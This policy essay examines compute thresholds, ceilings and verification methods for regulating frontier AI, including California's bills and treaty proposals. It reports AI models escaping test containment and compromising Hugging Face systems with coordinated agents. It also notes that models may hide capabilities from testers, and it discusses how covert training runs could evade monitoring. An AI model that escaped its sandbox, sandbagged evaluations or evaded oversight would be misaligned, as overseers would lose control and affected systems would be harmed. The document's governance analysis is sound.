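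Distillation could also affect whether Claude Opus 4.8 would be legal. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the base model of Mythos 5. If so, the compute used to train Mythos 5 would count toward Opus 4.8's total. Both models would be illegal at Nesov's earlier estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, but probably legal at the 3 × 10^26 he now supposes for the related Fable 5.0.

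The cap did not limit capability as Aguirre hoped. He wrote that hard global limits could keep AI's general capability at "approximately human level", but Astra stayed within the limit and still solved almost all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. His plan would have relied on the liability and licensing rules to control such a model.

The ceiling would start to constrain AI companies in 2027. Astra's successor could reach about 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP on the 400,000 GPUs expected for it. Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the Anthropic model delayed until January. A ban adopted now would therefore block the next generation of models at two of the leading companies, or force the companies to make them smaller.

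### How quickly a fixed ceiling loosens

Better algorithms weaken a fixed ceiling every year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take

10^27 / g^t

after t years, and the requirement falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis for the figure | Time until 10^26 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed in December 2028 |
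|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Image recognition, as cited by Aguirre | 2.5 years | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 3-fold | Older estimate cited by MIRI | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 9-fold | The 3-fold rate at double speed | 1.0 year | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The last row uses the most recent measurement of the overall pace, METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. At double speed, two years of threefold gains fit into one, for a yearly gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Ninefold is probably too high for efficiency alone, because METR's figure also reflects larger training runs. Nesov estimates that the new pretraining methods of 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, which is closer to the middle row.

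Even the threefold rate has loosened Aguirre's cap by a factor of 6.8 over 21 months, so a training run of 10^27 FLOP can now achieve what would have taken 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP when he wrote. A cap as strict today as his was in March 2025 would be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Astra used more than six times that limit, but most of the year's Claude models would still be legal.

Aguirre anticipated this problem, writing that a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long if efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year also applied to the most capable systems.

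### Lowering the limit, slowing the machines, buying time

The obvious remedy is to lower the ceiling as algorithms improve. Aguirre's international agency could do this, and could also raise the ceiling if developers found ways to guarantee safety. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel use a broad set of capability tests to decide when to change it. For example, if a new model matched the previous best with a third of the compute, the panel could cut the ceiling to a third of its previous level. But the panel would need reliable figures for training compute, which companies mostly keep secret.

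A lower ceiling could also ban existing models. Aguirre's rules prohibit using a model above the limit as well as training one, so cutting the cap to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would take Astra off the market unless the agency made an exception. The MIRI treaty avoids this by exempting older models. It would also keep the ceiling effective for longer by restricting research into better algorithms, and inspectors would check that monitored runs used only methods that existed before the treaty. However, governments would then have to police research as well as hardware.

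A cap on training compute wouldn't prevent a company from linking millions of copies of a legal model to work on one problem. A limit on computing speed of 10^20 FLOP/s would cover that system, even if training methods improved. The protection would be only partial, because a more efficient model also gets more done with each operation.

Aguirre's main answer is that a ceiling is worth having even if it erodes, because it gives us time to prepare. The earlier formula for effective compute, E = A × C, gives a rough estimate of how much time. A ceiling stops growth in the compute of the largest run (C), but algorithmic efficiency (A) keeps growing. The table shows how long effective compute takes to rise a hundredfold if the largest run grows 4.3-fold a year, its long-run rate, or 1.7-fold a year, its rate between Grok 4 and Astra.

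| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth of the largest run | Without a ceiling | With a ceiling | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8 years | 4.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 9-fold | 4.3-fold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 years | 2.1 years | 0.4 years |

A ceiling therefore buys the least time when algorithms are improving fastest, which is also when governments would most want it.

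The calculation assumes that the ceiling wouldn't change the pace of algorithmic progress, but it could speed it up or slow it down. Developers barred from larger runs could use the spare compute for experiments and find better methods sooner. But some methods help only in large runs, and a commenter in a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* estimates that these account for about 90% of algorithmic progress. If that is roughly right, a ceiling would also slow efficiency gains and provide more time than the table suggests.

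### The argument over Plan A

In December 2026, news about Claude's training compute started an argument about a different kind of agreement. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes Plan A as a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, for a treaty that slows the AI race while research on controlling AI continues. The treaty would begin with the United States and China, and each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked that it did.

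Plan A does not depend on a fixed ceiling. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, argues that more compute is good if countries coordinate its use, and that the effort devoted to safety matters more than the length of the slowdown. The plan would make advances in algorithms public, on the reasoning that this is safe because any cluster large enough to exploit them would be under observation.

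On 5 December backslashN questioned that reasoning. If frontier models need as little compute as Anthropic's figures suggest, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring might soon, or might already, be able to train something dangerous. backslashN called this bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute.

Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5.0 was one of the exceptions to McCandlish's statement and took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and 2026 methods cut the compute needed to a third, a secret project would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

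Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview about Plan A, report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1% could still be enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run. At 40% utilisation, about 11,000 H100s could do that run in 8.6 months. One percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is about 200,000, which could do it in two weeks if someone gathered them in one place. Secretly gathering even a tenth of them would be hard, but a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent it.

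Rodriguez and Cox also report that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. This may well be true, and it helps if the danger is that a covert project overtakes the open ones. An open project that trains with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP would stay far ahead of a covert one with 10^26. But that lead helps much less if a model at the level of Fable 5.0 is dangerous in the wrong hands regardless of what other models exist. The open projects would then have to use their lead to build defences.

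Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, drew the narrower conclusion that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so the pause can't last as long. Publishing new algorithms would shorten it further by giving covert projects the same gains as everyone else. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the number of H100s needed to match Fable 5.0 would fall from 11,000 to about 3,700 after one year and 1,200 after two. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100s. On those figures, a treaty meant to keep covert projects from building models of that level would become much harder to enforce within its first year.

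## The case for regulating by something other than training compute

Efficiency gains make a limit of 10^27 FLOP less effective, and they also let more capable models stay below a 10^26 threshold for regulation. Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is very uncertain and keeps changing, and that the thresholds governments had adopted would probably fail to reduce risk. Legislators and AI companies have since proposed several other ways to decide whom a law should cover and what it should limit.

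### Hooker's critique two years later

Part of Hooker's evidence was that small models kept overtaking large ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with more than 22 times as many parameters. The gap in training compute, which is what laws count, was smaller. Meta used about 15 trillion training tokens and Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion, so the standard formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. That is still a fivefold reduction in about seven months, but a pair picked because the small model won doesn't show how quickly compute requirements typically fall.

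Hooker also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at a given scale. She recommended keeping compute thresholds, but adjusting them as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

Developments since 2024 have mostly strengthened her argument. OpenAI reported that the score of o1, its first reasoning model, on a hard mathematics exam rose from roughly 20% to 80% when the model used about a hundred times as much inference compute. None of that compute counts towards a training total, and the amounts are tiny compared with a training run. A model with one trillion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^18 FLOP to write a million tokens of reasoning, one fifty-millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

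Distillation and fine-tuning often add very little to the training total. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 billion tokens generated by a stronger model takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Better counting rules therefore don't solve this problem unless they also count the compute behind the stronger model, as Aguirre's would.

Training compute predicts capability less well than it used to, but the two are probably still related, since OpenAI chose to make Astra its largest run. Epoch AI estimates how much progress came from larger runs and how much from better software by comparing training compute with a capability index, which puts many benchmark results on one scale. This requires both measurements, so a regulator that stopped collecting compute figures would find it harder to notice that models were becoming more efficient.

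### What California's reviews recommend

SB 53, California's 2025 law, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and recommend whether and how to update them in light of new technology, research and accepted standards. All three definitions depend on the 10^26 FLOP threshold. The first deadline is 1 January 2027, according to the state's listing for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

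Earlier, on 18 November 2026, the governor's office announced the recommendations of a broader state review in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The California Government Operations Agency wrote the review after consulting four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. The review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

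If legislators took "all" literally, the 10^26 FLOP threshold would no longer determine who has the basic duties. That would reverse a choice they made in 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, treated compute as an "initial filter". According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators then excluded foundation models below the compute threshold while narrowing SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns. This made training compute a condition for every duty the law places on developers.

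The governor's office justifies the new recommendations partly by citing dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments. In the best known, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but had not told the models to target Hugging Face. Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), described hundreds of agents coordinating.

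The incident is good evidence that a training total leaves out much of what matters. The models' totals would have been the same if OpenAI had contained them properly, and they don't include the inference compute needed to run hundreds of agents. The damage also happened during testing, so a developer's report on release would have come too late. In *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Mehta (2026) finds deep flaws in both the leading developers' security practices and AI regulation.

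But the public doesn't know how much compute those models took to train, so the incident doesn't show that a 10^26 threshold missed a dangerous model. Even a much lower threshold would have helped only if it came with a requirement to contain models during tests.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, came out eight days before the state's recommendations. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks, with companies disclosing what they know and public bodies checking it. It lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It also argues that the state should go further than SB 53 and must prepare for recursive self-improvement.

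If a threshold is meant to gather evidence, it should cover the companies from whose reports the state would learn the most. The 10^26 FLOP threshold does this only partly. One model above it is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, but SB 53 requires a release report only for models above the threshold, so Anthropic could release many of its most capable models without a report.

### A lower number

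The simplest remedy is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10^25 FLOP, and California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, introduced on 7 December 2026, would adopt that number. Mowshowitz's commentary *RTFB* (2026) summarises the bill as a tougher SB 53, with evaluators working inside the companies and real enforcement. The bill also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

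A tenfold cut may only partly restore the original standard. If algorithmic efficiency has improved threefold a year since President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, a run of 10^25 FLOP now achieves what would have taken about 3 × 10^26 then. On that assumption, a model trained today could fall below Anthropic's proposed line and still be more capable than one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2023.

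Limiting the rules to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, largely answers David Sacks's objection about the burden on small ones. A low compute threshold would then determine only which of a large developer's models need reports, since smaller developers would be exempt.

If efficiency triples every year, legislators would have to cut the threshold again, to 10^24 FLOP, by early 2029 to keep it equally strict. At that level, a rule without a size test would start to cover university laboratories. Anthropic's remedy could therefore work for several years with a size test, but for much less time without one.

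### Rules for companies

Some proposals make the developer's size or spending the main test. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The bill covers any organisation that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

Companies usually handle security, staff access and the containment of experiments across the whole organisation, so rules that apply to the company as a whole fit the way they work. Such rules can also cover a small distilled model or an unreleased one as easily as the flagship. Final training runs can be a small part of what Anthropic spends on compute, so its total spending identifies it as a leading developer much more reliably than the size of any one Claude model does.

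A test based on research spending would identify a new AI company earlier than one based on revenue. Such a company can train a very large model before it has many customers, so a revenue test could miss it for a year or more. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several indicators together, including more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, more than $500 million in AI revenue, more than 500 AI staff and training above 10^26 FLOP. It also has a separate requirement for the capability of the company's systems.

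A drawback of dollar limits is that a fixed spending limit on a single model loosens faster than a fixed compute limit if chips keep getting cheaper. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, Michigan's $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At the usual rate of price decline, the same money would buy twice as much by late 2028, and better algorithms would make each operation more productive.

The main objection to regulating developers by their finances is that a small, skilled team could copy efficient methods from others and build a dangerous model on a modest budget, without anything in its accounts standing out. Large companies may also restructure to avoid regulation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports worries that firms will stay just below SB 53's compute threshold or organise themselves to avoid its $500 million revenue threshold. Unlike cutting compute, moving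 revenue between subsidiaries doesn't make a developer less capable, although SB 53 blocks the easiest way of doing this by counting affiliates' revenue.

### Tests of capability

If lawmakers want to prevent serious cyberattacks, for example, the most direct approach is to test whether a model can carry them out. A test treats two equally capable models alike even if one took ten times as much compute to train. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also calls for an evidence-based discussion of whether the law should forbid the most dangerous capabilities.

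Microsoft's proposal would probably protect the public better than a filing that gives only the total training compute. But someone must first decide which models are advanced enough to test, and a good test takes time and expertise. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, because a model that fails at first may succeed with better instructions, more inference compute or access to tools. A model may also hide its ability, and testers can't test for dangers that nobody has thought of.

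Testing a model can itself be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed, so rules on isolating it have to apply before anyone knows its score.

The best reply in defense of compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate compute months before any test results exist, so a regulator can use it to choose which models to test, as Heim and Koessler recommend. Compute is also harder to dispute than test results. Counting rules can change a total substantially, but a regulator can fix the rules in advance and check the total against records, whereas experts may disagree about whether a test that finds no danger means that the model is safe or that the test was weak.

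### Limits on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures the immediate result of a training run instead of its size. If a model assigns probability p₁ to the first token that actually appears in a test text, p₂ to the second and so on, its average loss over T tokens is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model's prediction is as uncertain as a choice among two or three equally likely tokens. Better prediction lowers both loss and perplexity.

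In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. He thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly make use of that intelligence. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

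Unlike training compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data, so a developer that learns to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute gains no extra room under a loss limit. Tenobrus, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. Developers can also measure loss during pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan agrees that it helps to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of that stage.

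Kaplan nevertheless objects to basing a limit on loss, because loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. The Claude Sonnet models, for example, rose from 130 to 140 on Anthropic's capability index at nearly equal loss. A law banning any model with a loss below 0.88 on OpenAI's scale would have made GPT-4.5 illegal but allowed the reasoning model o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index.

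A developer could also change its model's loss by adjusting the training mixture or the format of the test, according to oaoage's summary of Kaplan's argument. A loss limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

A single legal limit would also be hard to apply because each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the losses fall but not the losses themselves. The regulator would have to test every model on the same text and keep that text out of every company's training data. If it leaked, a model could memorise it and score well without getting better at predicting anything else.

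Kaplan's data are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz also supports loss as one of several measures in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026). A sudden fall in loss would be a useful reason to examine a model before post-training, though a high loss could never prove that the finished model was safe.

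### Limits on research compute

The other major California bill, SB 27, would limit how much of its compute a developer can use to improve AI. Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December, the same day as AB 1. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but their *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) gives the most detailed account of its weaknesses.

| | AB 1 | SB 27 |
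|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Developers that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in 12 months and trained a model above 10^25 FLOP |
| Main measures | Evaluators inside companies, emergency shutdown powers, stronger enforcement | A cap on the share of compute used for research, and a delay before new models can do AI research |
| Effect on a 10^27 FLOP run | The run is legal, but the developer has more duties | The run is legal if it fits within the research cap and any later state limits |

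Under SB 27, research includes training, experiments and AI agents' work on AI development. The cap and the delay would start on 1 April 2027, but the bill leaves the cap's percentage and the delay's length blank. During the delay, a company could sell a new model and use it for safety work, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI progress in other ways, or require that a minimum share of compute go to safety.

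The argument for a research cap is that a 10^27 FLOP ceiling leaves developers free to run unlimited experiments and to use AI agents to find better algorithms, and those activities may now drive progress more than the largest run does. A research cap would put all of this under one limit, so developers would have to give up some experiments to do a very large run. Suppose the cap were 30% of compute spending and a developer had Anthropic's compute budget for the first half of 2026, $8.9 billion. It could spend about $2.7 billion on research in those six months, and a 10^27 FLOP run costing $1.4 billion would use about half of that.

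A percentage cap slows a growing company only once. If the company's compute quadruples every year, as Anthropic's spending has, the permitted research quadruples too. Cutting the research share from 66% to 33% puts the company back by

ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5 years

and after that research can grow as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues hope, "quite optimistically", that the whole bill would buy about a year. By the same arithmetic, the cap alone would have to cut the share to a quarter of its starting level to do that. A company could also earn more room for research by renting extra chips to serve customers.

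Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP. They think a newly trained model under that threshold could already beat the older, larger ones that companies may use after a delay of several months. This is plausible, but even if efficiency improved ninefold a year, which is probably too high an estimate, a new 10^25 FLOP model would only match a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model from six months earlier or a 10^26 FLOP model from about a year earlier. The loophole is therefore serious if most frontier models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, and less so if the best ones are close to or above that level.

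The bill also counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company might use half its chips for research at 40% utilisation and half for customers at 10%, since serving customers often leaves chips waiting for data. Research would be 80% of the total if the company counted the operations actually performed, but 50% if it multiplied each chip's peak speed by the hours of use. Independent checks of the companies' figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

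Better reporting would help, and Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor its figures on compute allocation. A standard method for calculating these figures matters more for a cap than for a public report, because a cap gives companies a reason to choose whichever method produces the lower number.

White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's legislature begins its main work on the bills on 4 January 2027. Congress could override them with the draft Great American AI Act, which Newsweek reports would block for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI-model development.

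### What the objections rule out

The loose relation between compute and risk is a much better argument against a ceiling than against a filter. Let q be the chance that a model above the threshold would cause a disaster costing D, and let e be the share of that harm that the rule would prevent. A rule that costs K per model is worth having if

q × e × D > K

Suppose a filter's paperwork and tests cost $1 million and prevent a tenth of the harm. For a $1 billion disaster, the filter pays for itself if q, the probability of the disaster, is above 1%. Suppose instead that a ceiling prevents all the harm but blocks a model that would have been worth $5 billion more than it cost. At the same 1%, the disaster would have to cost more than $500 billion to justify the ceiling. These figures are illustrative, but they show why people who support a ceiling nearly always have the loss of human control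 in mind.

Other objections concern only the threshold's level. Many frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is a reason to lower that threshold, and the burden on small developers is a reason to add a size test. Because compute requirements are falling, legislators should let a regulator revise the threshold. These objections don't show that a compute filter can't work, though the threshold needed could eventually fall so low that compute no longer separates frontier developers from everyone else.

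Inference, distillation and fine-tuning defeat a filter that uses compute alone. A threshold low enough to catch 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP of fine-tuning would also catch a huge number of harmless models. A company rule covers these changes when the original developer makes them. But if a small company adapts a powerful model whose weights are public, its compute and budget may both be too small to attract attention, and only capability tests or incident reports are likely to reveal the danger.

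Adding a second criterion to a compute test catches more dangerous models only if meeting either one is enough for the law to apply. Suppose that a compute test misses 30% of dangerous models, a company test misses 20%, and the errors are independent. A law that covers anyone who meets *either* test misses 6% (0.3 × 0.2), while one that requires *both* misses 44%. In practice, the 6% figure is too low because the errors overlap: a small, efficient developer can fall below both thresholds. SB 27 requires both, which is defensible for a cap that could slow a company's whole research programme. For light duties such as reporting incidents, requiring only one is better.

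## Whether outsiders could detect and verify a run of this size

A filter and a ceiling both depend on someone other than the developer being able to tell how much compute a model took. For now, regulators mostly rely on what developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, US and UK approaches had an independent technical means of confirming that a reported total was accurate, or that a developer had disclosed every run it should have.

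To check a claimed training run, an outsider would have to establish that a data centre with enough chips exists, that it is training a model, and how many FLOP the training took. Outsiders are good at finding large data centres, much worse at telling what the chips inside are doing, and hardly ever able to confirm the total. How much this matters depends on the rule. A rule that uses compute as a filter applies mainly to well-known companies, so its weak point is the totals they report. Verifying a treaty that sets a ceiling also requires ruling out undeclared data centres.

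### How visibility falls with size

A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 130,000 Blackwell chips at 40% utilisation. Smaller runs need proportionally fewer chips and less power:

| Training total (FLOP) | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents | IT power | How the site looks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 130,000 | 320,000 | 270 MW | Among the world's largest data centres |
| 10^26 | 13,000 | 32,000 | 27 MW | Large, and usually recognisable |
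| 10^25 | 1,300 | 3,200 | 2.7 MW | Much like an ordinary data centre or a hospital's cooling plant |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so the limit falls between the last two rows.

Cooling equipment reveals the larger sites. Cooling towers and big water-cooled chillers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW AI site needs just 2,000 square metres of floor, and a cooling tower on a building that small is unusual. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. At around 1 MW, operators tend to use air-cooled chillers, which hotels and supermarkets also have on their roofs. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air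 conditioning.

The 10 MW figure is uncertain. It comes from one open research project, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are too few to establish a detection limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

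A 270 MW site also leaves a paper trail, because the developer has to buy the electricity from a utility or generate it, and either will probably require contracts and permits. xAI's gas turbines near Memphis were easy for outsiders to count. But a 2.7 MW site is hard to identify by its power use, since somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 known data centres worldwide draw more than 1 MW.

A developer could use a smaller site by training for longer. Over 8.6 months, about the longest practical run, 10^27 FLOP would take about 45,000 Blackwell chips and 93 MW, which is still nine times the detection limit. A 10^26 FLOP run of the same length would need only 9 MW, just under the limit.

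These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 90-day run needs three times that many. At least as far as hidden sites are concerned, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is therefore far more realistic to verify than one of 10^24 or 10^25.

### What satellites, meters and sales records show

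Epoch AI already does this kind of monitoring. It finds candidate sites through public documents and earlier research, then confirms the details with permits, company filings and satellite images. For each site, it produces a dated estimate of capacity and usually identifies the owner and users. Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites, and those it had found when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote held only 15% of the world's AI chips.

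A site's capacity sets an upper limit on the compute used for a training run there, but that limit can be far above the amount actually used. Epoch AI put the Abilene site, where OpenAI pretrained Astra, at about 250,000 H100-equivalents in late March 2026 and 510,000 in late May. If the extra chips all started work in late May, the site could have performed about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP in the first half of the year at 40% utilisation, twice the estimate for Astra. Images of the buildings can't show how much of that compute went to Astra.

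Anthropic's New Carlisle site could reach 10^27 FLOP in five weeks using every chip, yet Sam McCandlish says that most of the company's 2026 models took less than a tenth of that much compute. Both statements can be true, because the chips could have been running experiments or serving customers, and satellite images could not have confirmed or refuted his claim.

Images can sometimes show that a site is in use, as the turning fans did at Huawei's Horinger campus, but they don't show what the chips are computing, because chips give off heat whatever the task. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because a data centre's load is high and flat through day and night, like that of a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, the largest of which draw up to 500 MW. According to Ansari, no published study has measured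 how often power monitoring would mistake other work for AI training. Ansari rates power monitoring as ready for crude detection of large clusters, but not yet for identifying AI without other evidence.

Sales records can help find chips outside the known sites. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

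A million H100-equivalents could perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, so the missing chips could in principle support a hidden run above the threshold. Someone would have to gather about a third of them, though, and then power and cool them without anyone noticing.

New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. Seven of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Such a registry could make it very hard to assemble a secret 10^27 FLOP cluster, but it wouldn't show what the chips are being used for.

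### What cloud providers could report

Companies that rent out chips have much more information than satellite images provide. For billing, they already record which chips a customer used, for how many hours and with what network connections. Ansari rates these records as usable for monitoring today.

Counting each customer's chip-hours would be a good way to detect a run of this size. A 10^27 FLOP run takes about 280 million Blackwell chip-hours at 40% utilisation. Under a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that Ansari describes, compute providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. If the threshold were 10^27 FLOP, a warning at the halfway mark would come at about 140 million chip-hours. The provider wouldn't need to see the customer's data or code.

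An alarm based on chip-hours would still be imprecise, because the compute they represent depends on utilisation and number format. At 16-bit speeds, 280 million chip-hours amount to 5 × 10^26 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^27 at 50%. Using 8-bit arithmetic could double both figures. Chip-hours can show that a customer might be near the threshold, but in a case as close as Astra's they can't show whether the run crossed it.

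The United States briefly had the beginnings of such a system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a duty to report large cloud jobs for foreign customers. According to Ansari, President Biden's order covered clusters with fast internal networks and a peak above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 40,000 Blackwell chips at 16-bit speeds. The cluster in the 10^27 example would have been more than three times over that threshold, while one built to reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would have been well under it. Nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company wanted to mislead the government.

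Another limitation is that a cloud provider's records are an independent check only when the provider and the developer are different companies. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, so its billing records could presumably narrow the estimate for Astra a great deal. Google and Meta train in their own data centres, so a report from either would be another self-report.

Providers could also look for the pattern of activity that training produces. Researchers have trained classifiers on records of power use, network traffic and processor activity from a computing cluster at MIT. The classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their training runs.

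Even with honest customers, a classifier that is 95% accurate can raise many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 large jobs are training runs and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it will flag about 48 training runs and about 48 other jobs, so half its alarms will be false. This hardly matters at 10^27 FLOP, because there are so few candidates that a regulator could ask about every one, but at 10^25 FLOP the false alarms would take up much more of the regulator's time.

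### Confirming the total

Only the developer's records can establish a run's total compute to within a few percent. If the training log gives the model's active parameters and token count, the regulator can calculate the total with the standard formula. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. To check that the log is genuine, an inspector can pick a checkpoint at random, rerun the training from there with the recorded data and settings, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

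A small sample goes a long way. If a fraction f of the stretches is false and the inspector repeats k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If a tenth of the log is false, repeating 29 randomly chosen stretches of training gives a 95% chance of catching at least one false stretch. If the log has 10,000 equal stretches, repeating 29 takes 0.29% of the original compute, or about $4 million for a 10^27 FLOP run that cost $1.4 billion. The check is simplest when the training is exactly reproducible, as Microsoft's was. Other developers' runs might match only approximately, and the inspector would have to decide how much difference to allow.

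This method confirms the work in the log but can't show that the log is complete. A developer could leave out the compute used to write synthetic data or the reinforcement learning attempts it discarded. The best safeguard is to compare the log with independent records of chip-hours. If the provider billed 280 million hours and the log accounts for only 200 million, the regulator can ask about the other 80 million. There may be an innocent explanation for the gap, since experiments use the same chips.

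Inspectors have the tools for simple versions of these checks, but Ansari found no jurisdiction that had set up a technical check. Only three of the eight treaty proposals include repeating declared workloads, while seven include on-site inspectors. Several also include cryptographic proofs of training, which would confirm what a developer ran without revealing the model or its data. Ansari counts these proofs among the least mature methods. As a fallback, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that a site switch off any chips if inspectors can't establish what they are doing. That may suit a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe, but it would be excessive for a filter that only requires reports.

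Chips could instead count their own operations, which would remove the need to estimate utilisation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but their designers meant them for debugging. Software can reach the counters through the chip's firmware, so a dishonest owner might alter the readings. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for domestic rules with cooperative companies, but the weakest option against an adversary.

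Two other designs are meant to be harder to cheat. James Petrie proposes scattering small security blocks across the chip, each of which allows a fixed amount of computation before requiring a new licence. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The other design puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data going in and out. This would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

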